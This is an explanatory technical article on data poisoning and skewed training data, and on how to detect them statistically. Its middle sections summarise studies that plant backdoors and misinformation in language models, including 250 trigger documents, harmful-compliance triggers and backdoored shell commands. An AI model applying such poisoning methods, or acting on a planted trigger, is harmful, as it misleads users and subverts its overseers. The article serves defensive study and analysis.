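Language models answer questions on so many subjects that no benchmark can cover them all. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, five of them about vaccines, and a model that would otherwise have answered those five correctly gets them all wrong. Its score falls by half a point, which is less than the standard error of roughly 1.4 points for a model that gets about 70% right.

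Alber, Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 by putting false medical text into the Pile, a popular training dataset for language models. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

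According to NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, the most popular open-source benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 article, concludes that benchmark scores can't serve as the primary sign of safety.

*Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* also describes a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. It compares a model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The paper reports that the check caught over 90% of the harmful output, but this rate doesn't show how often the check also flags sound advice. The check can only catch statements that conflict with a known fact. It would miss a risk estimate of 43% for a patient whose true risk is 60%, because that estimate contradicts nothing in such a database.

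Alber and colleagues inserted false text, so their study is evidence that benchmarks can miss damage, but not that a skewed mix of genuine text causes damage. A benchmark would probably miss a skew for the same reason, though. For example, a developer who tested a model only in English would not see the more favourable answers about China's government that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese.

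### Damage that tests do reveal

Ordinary tests do catch sabotage that wrecks accuracy everywhere, such as the reshuffling attacks that left image classifiers barely more accurate than guessing. They can also catch very large distortions within a group. When Kulkarni and colleagues falsified all of the youngest group's positive labels, its AUC fell to 0.05 below the overall figure, a statistically significant difference. If Clinic B sends no scans, a developer who lists the results by clinic will see an empty row for it.

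The best test for smaller distortions uses data collected separately, without the process that shaped the training data. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* cites earlier benchmark research in which newly collected test sets revealed drops in performance that the original tests had hidden. Such a test can be fairly small if it samples the right group. Of 500 new patients from Clinic B, about 100 would be diseased, and the standard error of the detection rate would be 4 or 5 points, small enough to clearly distinguish a rate of 60% from the 80% at Clinic A. If the new patients came from both clinics in the usual mix, the developer would need about 5,000 to get 100 diseased patients from Clinic B.

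Testing a model on separate data cannot reveal harm to groups missing from that data. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested their models on two much larger outside collections, and the bias against most other groups appeared there too. The harm to the youngest group did not appear, because neither collection included children.

Outside data can also contain the same misleading cue. DeGrave and colleagues found differences in patient positioning in both of their datasets, so some of the 0.76 their model scored in Spain may not have come from signs of disease. They concluded that passing an external test isn't enough to show that a model relies on the right evidence. Zech and colleagues describe a cue that could be present in almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A model that learned to detect tubes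 might score well on scans from many hospitals and still miss new patients who don't have one yet.

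## How these threats differ from adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an example's content that an attacker computes to mislead a model, either during training or in use. A skewed or mislabelled training set can also mislead a model, even when the content of every example is genuine. The two kinds of attack can cause the same wrong answer, but they leave different evidence and need different defences.

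### Changing an input after training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to fool a finished model. The model's settings $\theta$ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the model's error most within a size limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

For example, a linear classifier might score a scan on three measurements with weights $w = (2, -3, 1)$ and label it diseased if the score is above zero. A diseased patient's scan has measurements $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$, so its score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the model is right. An attacker who can change each measurement by at most 0.1 reduces the score most by lowering the two with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight. The altered scan has measurements (0.4, 0.3, 0), so its score is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.1,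 and the model labels it healthy.

The score fell by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, or 0.1 × 6. In an image, that sum can be large even if each weight is tiny. With 10,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, a change of 0.01 per pixel moves the score by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.01.

A change that matches the signs of the weights at nearly every pixel is strong evidence of an attack, since noise would almost never produce it. A missing batch of scans is much weaker evidence because it often has an innocent cause.

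An attacker doesn't always need to see a model's weights. According to the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Hamin and colleagues, recent methods can fool a classifier using only its predictions, typically after fewer than 1,000 queries.

### Changing content before training

In perturbation poisoning, the altered content enters the training set. The attacker wants the trained model to give a chosen wrong answer $y'$ for a target $x_t$, and changes some training examples slightly to bring this about:

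$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x_t),\,y'\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The problem has the same two levels as choosing which genuine records to add, but here the attacker chooses how to alter records. The attacker can leave all the labels $y_i$ correct, which researchers call clean-label poisoning.

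Altering training scans and selectively deleting them can have the same effect on a model. Suppose a very simple classifier averages one measurement over the healthy scans and over the diseased scans, then sets its threshold halfway between the two averages. If five healthy scans measure −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the diseased scans average 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the model detects a diseased patient who measures 0.54. If an attacker adds 0.1 to every healthy scan, the healthy average rises to 0.1, the threshold moves to 0.55, and the model misses the patient. Deleting the two lowest healthy scans also raises the healthy average to 0.1 and produces exactly the same model. Comparing any of the five altered scans with its original would reveal the first attack, but the three scans left after the deletion would all match their originals.

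### Where NIST's taxonomy puts each threat

Hamin and colleagues classify attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. They call attacks on finished models through altered inputs "evasion" and attacks during training "poisoning". They then divide data poisoning by whether it aims to degrade the model generally, change its answer for a few targets, or plant a backdoor.

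| Threat | Place in the 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Altered input after training | Evasion |
| Altered training content | Poisoning, including clean-label forms |
| Labels that an attacker falsifies | Label flipping, a form of poisoning |
| Genuine records added for their effect | Fits data poisoning by insertion |
| Genuine records withheld | Not named in the main definition of data poisoning |
| Batches reordered | Closest to "source code control", which mentions random number generators |
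| Expired domains bought to replace linked content | An example of data poisoning |
| False source, date or group tags | Not named in the definitions |
| Accidental skew or mislabelling | Outside the scope |

The main definition describes a data poisoner as someone who controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples", so it doesn't cover deletion. The glossary has a broader definition, control of "some or all" of the training data, which could cover withholding. A false clinic tag could count as a modified sample if "sample" includes the tag, but the definitions don't specify whether it does.

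Hamin and colleagues deliberately exclude from the taxonomy design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but a security team that used the main definition as a checklist could overlook records that never arrived.

### Five points of comparison

| | Adversarial example | Perturbation poisoning | Skewed sampling | False metadata |
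|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The content of an input | The content of training examples | Which examples the model sees, how often or in what order | Labels, tags, links or descriptions |
| When | After training | Before or during training | Before or during training | Before or during training |
| What an attacker must control | The input, plus some access to the model or a similar one | Some training examples | A step that supplies, selects or loads examples | The field, or the process that fills it in |
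| Can one record reveal it? | Yes, if the original is available | Yes, if the original is available | Usually not | Yes, if an independent record gives the true value |
| Where the harm appears | On the altered input | On a trigger or chosen targets, sometimes everywhere | Often across a subgroup, sometimes on one target | Often across a subgroup, sometimes on one target |

The fourth row matters most for an investigation. A curator can show that somebody changed a scan by comparing it with the original, and can show that a tag is wrong by checking the clinic's own register. But if half of Clinic B's diseased scans are missing, the remaining scans will all pass both checks, and the curator can detect the loss only by comparison with an outside figure.

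The difference in the last row affects who can be harmed. An adversarial example causes harm only when an attacker presents it to the model. A backdoor also causes harm only when its trigger is present, and Hamin and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and later inputs. A skewed sample can lead to a wrong answer for an ordinary patient from Clinic B on the model's first day, without anyone tampering with that patient's scan.

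### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

The amount of bad data that an attacker needs also differs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this amount for backdoors in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, aiming to make them produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

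They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and repeated each setting three times, for a total of 72 models. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. They judged success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the model's output is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks caused rises of more than 200.

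Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

A likely reason is that the clean data contain nothing to contradict the backdoor. If a trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, the model can learn what follows it only from those documents, however much other text it is trained on. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the poisoned documents.

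A skewed sample usually has to outweigh contrary evidence in the rest of the data, so its effect depends on the share of records affected. Deleting 1,000 of Clinic B's 2,000 diseased scans halved the odds of disease in that clinic's data and lowered the score for a patient with a 60% risk from 60% to 43%. If Clinic B had sent ten times as many scans, deleting 1,000 of its 20,000 diseased ones would multiply the odds by 0.95, and the same patient would score about 59%. The attacker would have to delete 10,000 scans to have the original effect.

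Attacks that flip labels to harm a whole subgroup also follow this rule. Hamin and colleagues report that these attacks need a number of poisoned records proportional to the size of the subgroup.

Experiments with planted opinions suggest that language models behave similarly when there is no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tests how text planted in public discussions changes which of two entities a model favours. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference for the planted favourite rose by 3.0 points when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The number of planted tokens presumably rose along with their share, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two matters. However, the effect of a given share stayed roughly stable as the models grew, particularly at the higher shares.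 Larger models normally train on more text, so they would have seen more planted text for about the same effect, which suggests that the share matters more than the number.

The contrast has exceptions, such as false stories on subjects that few other sources cover and omission attacks on a patient who resembles few others in the data.

### Limits of the 250-document result

Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, and their largest model was small by current standards. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted the poisoned data. They did not determine whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

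*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines that last question by testing small models on requests for shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). For one of its two poison designs, it reports an average success rate of 0.8% after pretraining in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and between 4.8% and 8.7% after the later stages. Models trained the same way on clean data never showed the backdoor. The ranges around these averages are wide, but the results suggest that a backdoor can survive post-training and still fail most of the time.

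Planted preferences may persist less in larger models. In the propaganda experiments, fine-tuning on example conversations left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poisoning depends on model size and on how far training has progressed. This result is hard to compare with the finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents, so the two may not conflict. The 2026 paper sets the amount of poison as a share of the training tokens, and one of its measures is how much worse the model predicts clean text. A successful backdoor barely changes those predictions.

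### Defences against altered inputs

Adversarial training, one of the more durable defences against adversarial examples, trains the model on altered inputs with their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training sums the loss over only the examples in the training set. If one clinic's scans of diseased patients are missing, the model learns the wrong risk for that clinic's patients and also learns to keep that answer when someone changes a few pixels. False labels enter the loss uncorrected as $y_i$.

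Randomized smoothing in its usual form also doesn't protect against changes to the training set. The model classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and gives the most common answer, which provably stays the same under small changes to that input.

But smoothing can also defend against training data attacks if the developer adds the noise somewhere else. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) credits Rosenfeld and co-authors with using smoothing against flipped training labels and showing that it can also handle attacks that replace whole examples.

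Outlier filters can work against crude poisoning, but they are poorly suited to these threats. The deletion at Clinic B leaves no outliers for a filter to detect. A filter might catch atypical genuine scans that an attacker has added, but it would also remove legitimately included scans from patients with unusual disease.

Differential privacy also applies to these threats in principle. It adds randomness to training so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its strictest form, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a privacy setting, and $k$ records change it by at most $e^{k\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is a factor of about 2.7 for ten deletions but $e^{100}$ for a thousand, which is too large to provide any protection.

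### Training in partitions and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi's 2020 method, Deep Partition Aggregation, gives a more concrete guarantee. The developer divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. According to Hanneke and colleagues, the method allows for attackers who add or remove examples, so it covers small selection attacks even if every record is genuine.

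The method must assign each record to a part using only the record itself, for example its hash. If it assigned records by their position in a list, deleting the first one would shift all the others and could change every part. With a hash, one insertion or deletion affects only one part and can change at most one vote. Training on each part must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always gives the same model.

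Suppose the developer divides the two clinics' 100,000 scans into 500 parts of about 200. For one patient, 310 models vote "diseased" and 190 vote "healthy". Each vote that switches narrows the gap of 120 by two. After 59 switches the result is 251 to 249, and the answer is still "diseased". In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer is safe against any $r$ insertions or deletions for which

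$$n_1-n_2>2r$$

Here that allows $r$ = 59. A sixtieth switch would produce a tie, so the answer would depend on the tie-breaking rule. Replacing a scan means deleting one and inserting another, which may affect two parts, so the guarantee covers only 29 replacements. If the hash uses only the image, a changed label counts once because the scan stays in its part.

The guarantee covers only 59 deletions, far fewer than the 1,000 at Clinic B, which could reach every one of the 500 parts. More parts would help, but each model would learn from less data. To cover 316 deletions, the limit that the omission experiments would imply for a collection of this size, the developer would need at least 633 parts even if all the models agreed, which would leave fewer than 160 scans per model. Each part would contain about three of Clinic B's diseased scans, which is very little to learn from.

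The guarantee also means only that the answer would have been the same without the last 59 changes. If the collection was already skewed before those changes, the vote may certify the wrong answer.

### A limit on every defence

There are also proven limits on how well any training method can do against an attacker who knows the test case and can replace a share $\eta$ of the training data. The limits depend on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Hanneke and colleagues proved that if some model in the class fits the true rule perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to $d\eta$. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that if no model does, the best achievable error exceeds that of the best model in the class by roughly $\sqrt{d\eta}$. With $d = 1$ and 1%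 of the data replaced, the two limits are on the order of 1% and 10%, ignoring constant factors.

The proof of the second result uses an attack that looks much like a skewed sample. Suppose a group of scans all look identical, and a share $p$ of them are diseased. A good method should nearly always answer "healthy" when $p$ is 40% and "diseased" when it is 60%. Between those shares, its chance of answering "diseased" has to rise from near 0 to near 1, which averages about 5 percentage points for each point of $p$. So there must be some share where that chance is about 10 percentage points higher when $p$ is one point above it than when $p$ is one point below it.

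The attacker only needs to replace a few diseased scans with healthy ones, or the reverse. Chornomaz and colleagues note that the result can be indistinguishable from an honest sample with a slightly different $p$. Even a perfect outlier filter would find nothing, because the attack changes only the proportions.

### Attacks that fit both descriptions

Some attacks use genuine content to produce the effects of perturbation. Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor using genuine images whose gradients imitated those of a poisoned batch. Checking the images would not reveal a trigger, but methods that inspect the trained model could still apply. Hamin and colleagues describe several that try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, although these generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern.

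Label changes also fall into both categories, counting as false metadata here and as poisoning in NIST's taxonomy. Both classifications are useful because a false label is an error that someone can check, and a model learns from it as it would from other poisoned data.

Label spoofing is harder to classify. Hamin and colleagues use malware detection to illustrate clean-label poisoning because attackers can submit files but outside antivirus tools assign the labels. Lan and colleagues' attack gets around that separation by altering a file so that the tools mislabel it. The model's features stay the same, so a defence that limits changes to the model's input would have no change to limit.

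## Detecting a skewed sample by statistics

Every record in a skewed sample can look normal, so to detect the skew a developer has to compare the whole training set with a reference sample, which is data or figures obtained independently. The simplest test compares a percentage from the training set with the corresponding percentage from the reference sample. More general tests can compare images or text directly, but they usually need more data and their results are harder to interpret.

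### Comparing proportions

The developer counts the records that have some property, such as a "diseased" label, and compares their share $\hat p$ among $n$ records with the share $p_0$ that the reference predicts:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The test measures how many standard errors the observed share is from the expected share. A true random sample lands more than 1.96 standard errors away only 5% of the time. The test gives these results for the two clinics after someone deletes 1,000 of Clinic B's diseased scans or retags them as Clinic A's.

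| | Group tested | Expected share diseased | Share found | Standard errors from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Clinic B | 20% | 11.1% | −21 |
| Deletion | Both clinics | 11% | 10.1% | −9 |
| Retagging | Clinic B | 20% | 11.1% | −21 |
| Retagging | Clinic A | 10% | 11.0% | +10 |
| Retagging | Both clinics | 11% | 11.0% | 0 |

A developer who checked only the overall rate would find the deletion but not the retagging, which only a test by clinic reveals.

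Smaller changes need more records. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 10% to 9% at the 5% level, the developer needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.10\times0.90}+0.84\sqrt{0.09\times0.91}}{0.10-0.09}\right)^2\approx 6{,}900$$

This assumes that the 10% is known exactly. If it is an estimate from another sample, the developer needs about 13,500 records in each sample. Many training sets are far larger than that, but a carefully checked reference sample may not be.

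Suppose the developer pays for an independent reading of scans from 2,000 new patients in the usual mix, about 200 of them from Clinic B. After the deletion, the overall disease rate in the training set is about 1.3 standard errors below the rate in this reference sample, which could easily be chance. Clinic B's rate in the training set is about 3.1 standard errors below its reference rate, even though that comparison uses only a tenth of the new patients. Choosing the right subgroup matters more here than having a larger sample.

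A large reference is also useless if it has the same skew as the sample. If the developer takes Clinic B's expected rate from the depleted export, the expected and observed rates are both 11.1% and the test detects no difference. A reference that is slightly wrong by honest mistake makes a large, sound sample look skewed. If a published figure puts Clinic A's disease rate at 10.5% when it is really 10%, the rate in a sound set of 90,000 scans from that clinic will be about five standard errors below the published figure. Finding a trustworthy reference and the right subgroup is usually harder than getting enough statistical power.

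Testing many subgroups produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, about five of 100 properly sampled subgroups will fail the test. Dividing the level by 100 raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard errors, and the gap at Clinic B is still well above it. But the developer can't test a subgroup if no field in the data identifies it.

### Kernel two-sample tests

A test of proportions requires the developer to decide what to count. A two-sample test asks a broader question, whether two sets of records could have come from the same distribution. One common version uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that scores how similar two records are. If $X$ and $X'$ are random training records and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random reference records, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

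$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(X,X')]+E[k(Y,Y')]-2E[k(X,Y)]$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy between two sets is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

In the simplest case, the kernel equals 1 for two records with the same clinic and diagnosis and 0 for any other pair. The squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the two sets' shares of each clinic and diagnosis combination. The deletion lowers the share of diseased Clinic B scans from 2% to about 1% of the collection and raises the other three shares slightly, so the squared MMD is about 0.00017.

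For images, developers often use a Gaussian kernel, which gives a score near 1 to similar images and near 0 to very different ones:

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The developer can use a permutation test to judge whether a discrepancy is larger than chance would produce. A program pools the two sets, then repeatedly divides the pool at random into two new sets of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. If none of 999 random divisions gives a value as large as the original, the p-value is 0.001. The developer chooses a significance level beforehand and rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal if the p-value is below it, as *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) describes.

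The test's main weakness is that it depends on the kernel. According to *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), the Gaussian kernel gives an MMD of zero only if the two distributions are equal, so a large enough sample will reveal any difference. The sample size needed depends on the kernel's width, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is very small, each scan resembles only itself, and if it is very large, all scans look alike.

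A common rule sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled data (*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, 2023). In about 81% of random pairs from the pooled scans, both scans come from Clinic A, so the median mostly reflects differences among Clinic A's scans and may be a poor choice for finding a change at Clinic B. According to *MMD-B-Fair* (2022), simple default kernels can need unreasonable numbers of samples when the distributions are complicated.

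The 2020 paper on deep kernels instead trains a neural network on part of the data to find a kernel that separates the two sets well, then runs the test on the rest. In its experiments, these learned kernels outperformed simple ones. But the MMD is a single number, so a developer who gets an alarm still has to find out which scans are missing.

### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

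A classifier can make the difference easier to find. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a test with five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of training and reference records, and label each with the set it came from.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the others to predict which set a record came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on the records set aside.
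5. Calculate how likely that accuracy would be if the two sets had the same distribution.

If the distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on $n$ records should be about 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$.

This test can find both the deletion and the retagging if the classifier receives the clinic tag and the diagnosis, but it needs many records if the developer tests both clinics together. After the deletion, the best possible classifier would be right only 50.5% of the time, because the two mixes differ in only about 1% of their records. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power implies that the developer would have to set aside about 63,000 records for an 80% chance of detecting the deletion. If the developer tests Clinic B alone, the best possible accuracy is 54.4%, and about 780 records are enough for the same chance.

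The classifier's individual predictions also help locate the problem. A well-trained classifier would give a diseased Clinic B scan about a 66% chance of coming from the reference and every other kind of scan slightly under 50%. The developer could see from this that the training set has too few diseased scans from Clinic B.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested the method on papers from a machine learning conference, measuring accuracy on 138 to 394 papers. A small neural network distinguished papers on different topics in every trial, while the standard MMD test succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the topics. These results show that the method can compete with kernel tests, but a difference in topic is much easier to detect than the loss of 1% of a collection.

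A classifier can also succeed for an irrelevant reason. Zech and colleagues' network, for example, recognised which hospital an X-ray came from. If the reference scans came from a different machine, a similar network could distinguish the two sets almost perfectly even if nobody had deleted anything. The developer would need reference scans from the same machines, or would have to compare only diagnoses and other fields instead of the images.

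### Estimating the disease rate without diagnoses

The reference sample may have no labels, since expert readings cost money. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate the share of each label in such a sample using an existing model, even an inaccurate one. The method assumes label shift, meaning that the share of each label may differ between two datasets but examples with the same label look the same in both.

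The developer first measures how often the model gives each answer for each true label, using labelled scans that it wasn't trained on. These rates form a confusion matrix. The developer then runs the model on the unlabelled reference scans and counts its answers. With two labels, the share of scans that the model flags as diseased is

$$\text{share flagged}=s\,q+f\,(1-q)\quad\text{so}\quad q=\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{s-f}$$

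Here $q$ is the unknown disease rate, $s$ is the share of diseased scans the model flags, and $f$ is the share of healthy scans it flags.

Suppose a model trained after the deletion flags 80% of Clinic B's diseased scans and 10% of its healthy ones. On 1,000 new patients from the clinic, it flags 24%. The estimated disease rate is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70, or 20%, with a standard error of about 2 points. The training set's rate is 11.1%, so the developer can see that diseased scans are missing. The estimate works despite the damage to the model because the deletion was random among Clinic B's diseased scans and did not change what those scans typically look like. The estimate also gives the weights needed to correct the training set.

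The test fails if a quality filter removed the blurred half of the diseased scans. Suppose the model treats blurred scans as healthy and flags only 10% of them. It will then flag 45% of new diseased patients instead of 80%, and 17% of all new patients. The formula then estimates that 10% of new patients have the disease, which is close to the false disease rate in the training set, so the test does not detect the removal. The developer measured $s$ only on sharp scans and cannot tell from them that it is wrong for blurred ones.

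Lipton and colleagues' method also fails if the training data contain no examples of some label. It cannot work if $s$ and $f$ are equal either, because the model's answers then carry no information about the disease. If $s$ and $f$ are nearly equal, the formula divides by a small number, which greatly magnifies any random error.

The method can be very effective when its assumptions hold. In tests on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues found that comparing a model's answers detected label shift better than applying a kernel test to the images, and almost as well as a test that used the true labels.

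### A biased subset that looks representative

A dishonest supplier could try to choose records that pass these tests. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) studies a decision-maker, such as a lender, who publishes some past decisions as evidence of fairness. Every published record is genuine, but the lender picks them so that two groups have the same approval rate.

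Many subsets meet that condition, so the lender picks the one most like the full data. Fukuchi and colleagues measure similarity by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total distance that records must move to turn one dataset into the other. They find the best subset with a standard algorithm for sending goods through a network at the lowest cost.

In one simulated example, incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender approves people in one group if they earn more than 0.5 and people in the other if they earn more than 0.3, so the approval rates are 50% and 70%. The lender can make both rates look like 60% by choosing which people near the cut-offs to include in the sample. In the first group, replacing a rejected applicant who earns 0.49 with an approved one who earns 0.51 raises the approval rate but barely changes the distribution of incomes.

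The researchers chose 200 of 1,000 records this way and compared them with an independent reference sample of 200 people. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the target approval rate was 60%, the test at the 5% level flagged the biased subset about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an unbiased sample. A cruder method, which picks records at random within each combination of group and decision, was easier to detect when the researchers tested each group separately.

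Fukuchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on COMPAS, the records of criminal defendants that Chang and colleagues also used. Here they used distance as the detector because tests that compare several features at once were too weak. A biased subset of 2,000 records was about as far from the reference sample as a random subset was. They got similar results on the Adult census records.

The claim that nobody can detect this kind of fraud in practice is too strong, partly because the detector's reference sample didn't include the lender's decisions. An auditor who had the decisions for the 200 people in that sample would see approval rates of about 50% and 70%, a gap of roughly three standard errors.

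The samples in the simulated example were also small. Approval there depends only on income and group, so if 60% of the first group's published records are approvals, 60% of the people in those records must earn more than 0.5, compared with 50% in the population. The lender can't avoid this 10-point gap, however carefully it chooses the records. With 100 people per group in each sample, the test needs a gap of about 19 points to detect a difference, but with 1,000 it needs only about 6. The lender could hide the bias better if its decisions also depended on something missing from the published records.

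The experiment concerns audits rather than training, but a supplier could select training records the same way. To detect this, the developer would need independent records that include the labels, because checking that the ages and incomes look right wouldn't be enough.

### Drift in chest X-rays during COVID-19

Developers often monitor a deployed model's accuracy and, if it is stable, assume that the input hasn't changed much. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. They compared the performance of a model that looks for 14 findings with the results of three detectors based on the MMD. One detector compared summaries of the images, another compared the model's outputs, and the third combined the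 two.

The first wave of COVID-19 changed the X-rays in ways that were obvious to radiologists. A previously uncommon pattern appeared in many lungs, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. The model's average AUC hardly moved, so tracking performance alone did not reveal the drift. The combined detector found it after a delay.

The stable AUC may still have accurately measured how well the model ranked cases. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so the model could have remained equally good at its original task while the patients changed. But Kore and colleagues got their ground-truth labels from a program that read the radiologists' reports, and they warn that drift can affect such labels too.

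In further experiments, the researchers replaced part of a set of 4,000 images with images from one kind of patient. The combined detector flagged the change when they replaced 5% of the images with images of people aged 18 to 35, which raised that group's share from about 6% to 11%. For patients aged 65 or over, it needed a 30% replacement, which raised their share from about 62% to 73%. The researchers could not fully explain these differences. For men, it needed a 40% replacement, and with sets of 500 images the detector never gave a significant result.

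A detector this insensitive would probably miss the deletion at Clinic B, which changes the mix by only about 1%. Performance measures for individual findings were more sensitive than overall averages, but they were also noisy.

A detector can raise an alarm even when the model hasn't got worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two existing chest X-ray models on images changed in 30 ways, such as by blurring or adjusting the brightness. A detector that used the models' internal representations raised an alarm for 97% of the changes, while one that used their outputs did so for 52%. The researchers also altered the representations in six ways that left the outputs the same. The first detector flagged all six and the second flagged none.

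Neither model met the study's own minimum standard for accuracy, so these alarm rates may not apply to models used in hospitals. The six controlled changes are still good evidence that a detector can respond to something that doesn't affect a model's answers. An alarm on a training set is a reason to look for the records that caused it, but it doesn't prove that those records will do harm.

### A proof that covers effective attacks

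Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, argue that any attack that works must also be detectable. Their method compares a suspect dataset with one that the developer knows is clean. For a given input, it lists the labels that are plausible under each dataset, and flags the input if the two lists have no label in common.

For example, suppose someone has poisoned a dataset so that a small coloured square makes a model classify military jets as airliners. For a picture of a military jet with the square, the clean data support only the label "military jet" and the poisoned data support only "airliner".

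The method decides which labels are plausible by conformal prediction. It gives each possible label a p-value, the share of comparison examples that fit the model no better than the input does with that label, and keeps the labels whose p-value is above a threshold $\epsilon$. If the two datasets are independent and the order of the records within each doesn't matter, the chance that the lists have no label in common is at most

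$$1-(1-\epsilon)^2$$

With $\epsilon$ = 0.05, that is 9.75%. An empty overlap is therefore unusual for honest data, while an effective attack always produces one.

The second half of that argument follows largely from how Esfandiari and colleagues define an "effective" attack: the clean data must rule out the attacker's label, and the poisoned data must rule out every other label. The proof also assumes a finite set of labels and an attacker who plants a trigger by changing existing records, so it doesn't cover attacks that add records.

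The experiments were encouraging within those limits. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the method missed 1.2% to 1.4% of test images with the trigger and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. With 1% of a traffic-sign dataset poisoned, it missed 1.4% to 14.3%, depending on the threshold. It also worked fairly well against a form of perturbation poisoning, missing 9%.

These figures may be better than a developer would get in practice. The suspect dataset was an altered copy of the clean one. Two separately collected datasets would differ in more ways, which could cause more false alarms. The method also examines particular inputs, so finding a backdoor requires an input that contains the trigger. In one test on CIFAR-10, it flagged 9.8% of the images with a trigger even when the suspect dataset contained no poison, so some detections were probably due to the images looking odd.

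The definition of an effective attack is the main obstacle to detecting a skewed sample. The deletion at Clinic B lowers a patient's estimated risk from 60% to 43%. "Diseased" and "healthy" are both plausible at either figure, so the two lists would normally overlap and the method wouldn't flag the patient. Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open the wider question of whether someone could poison a dataset using only normal-looking records in the wrong order or with the wrong frequency, as most sampling attacks do.

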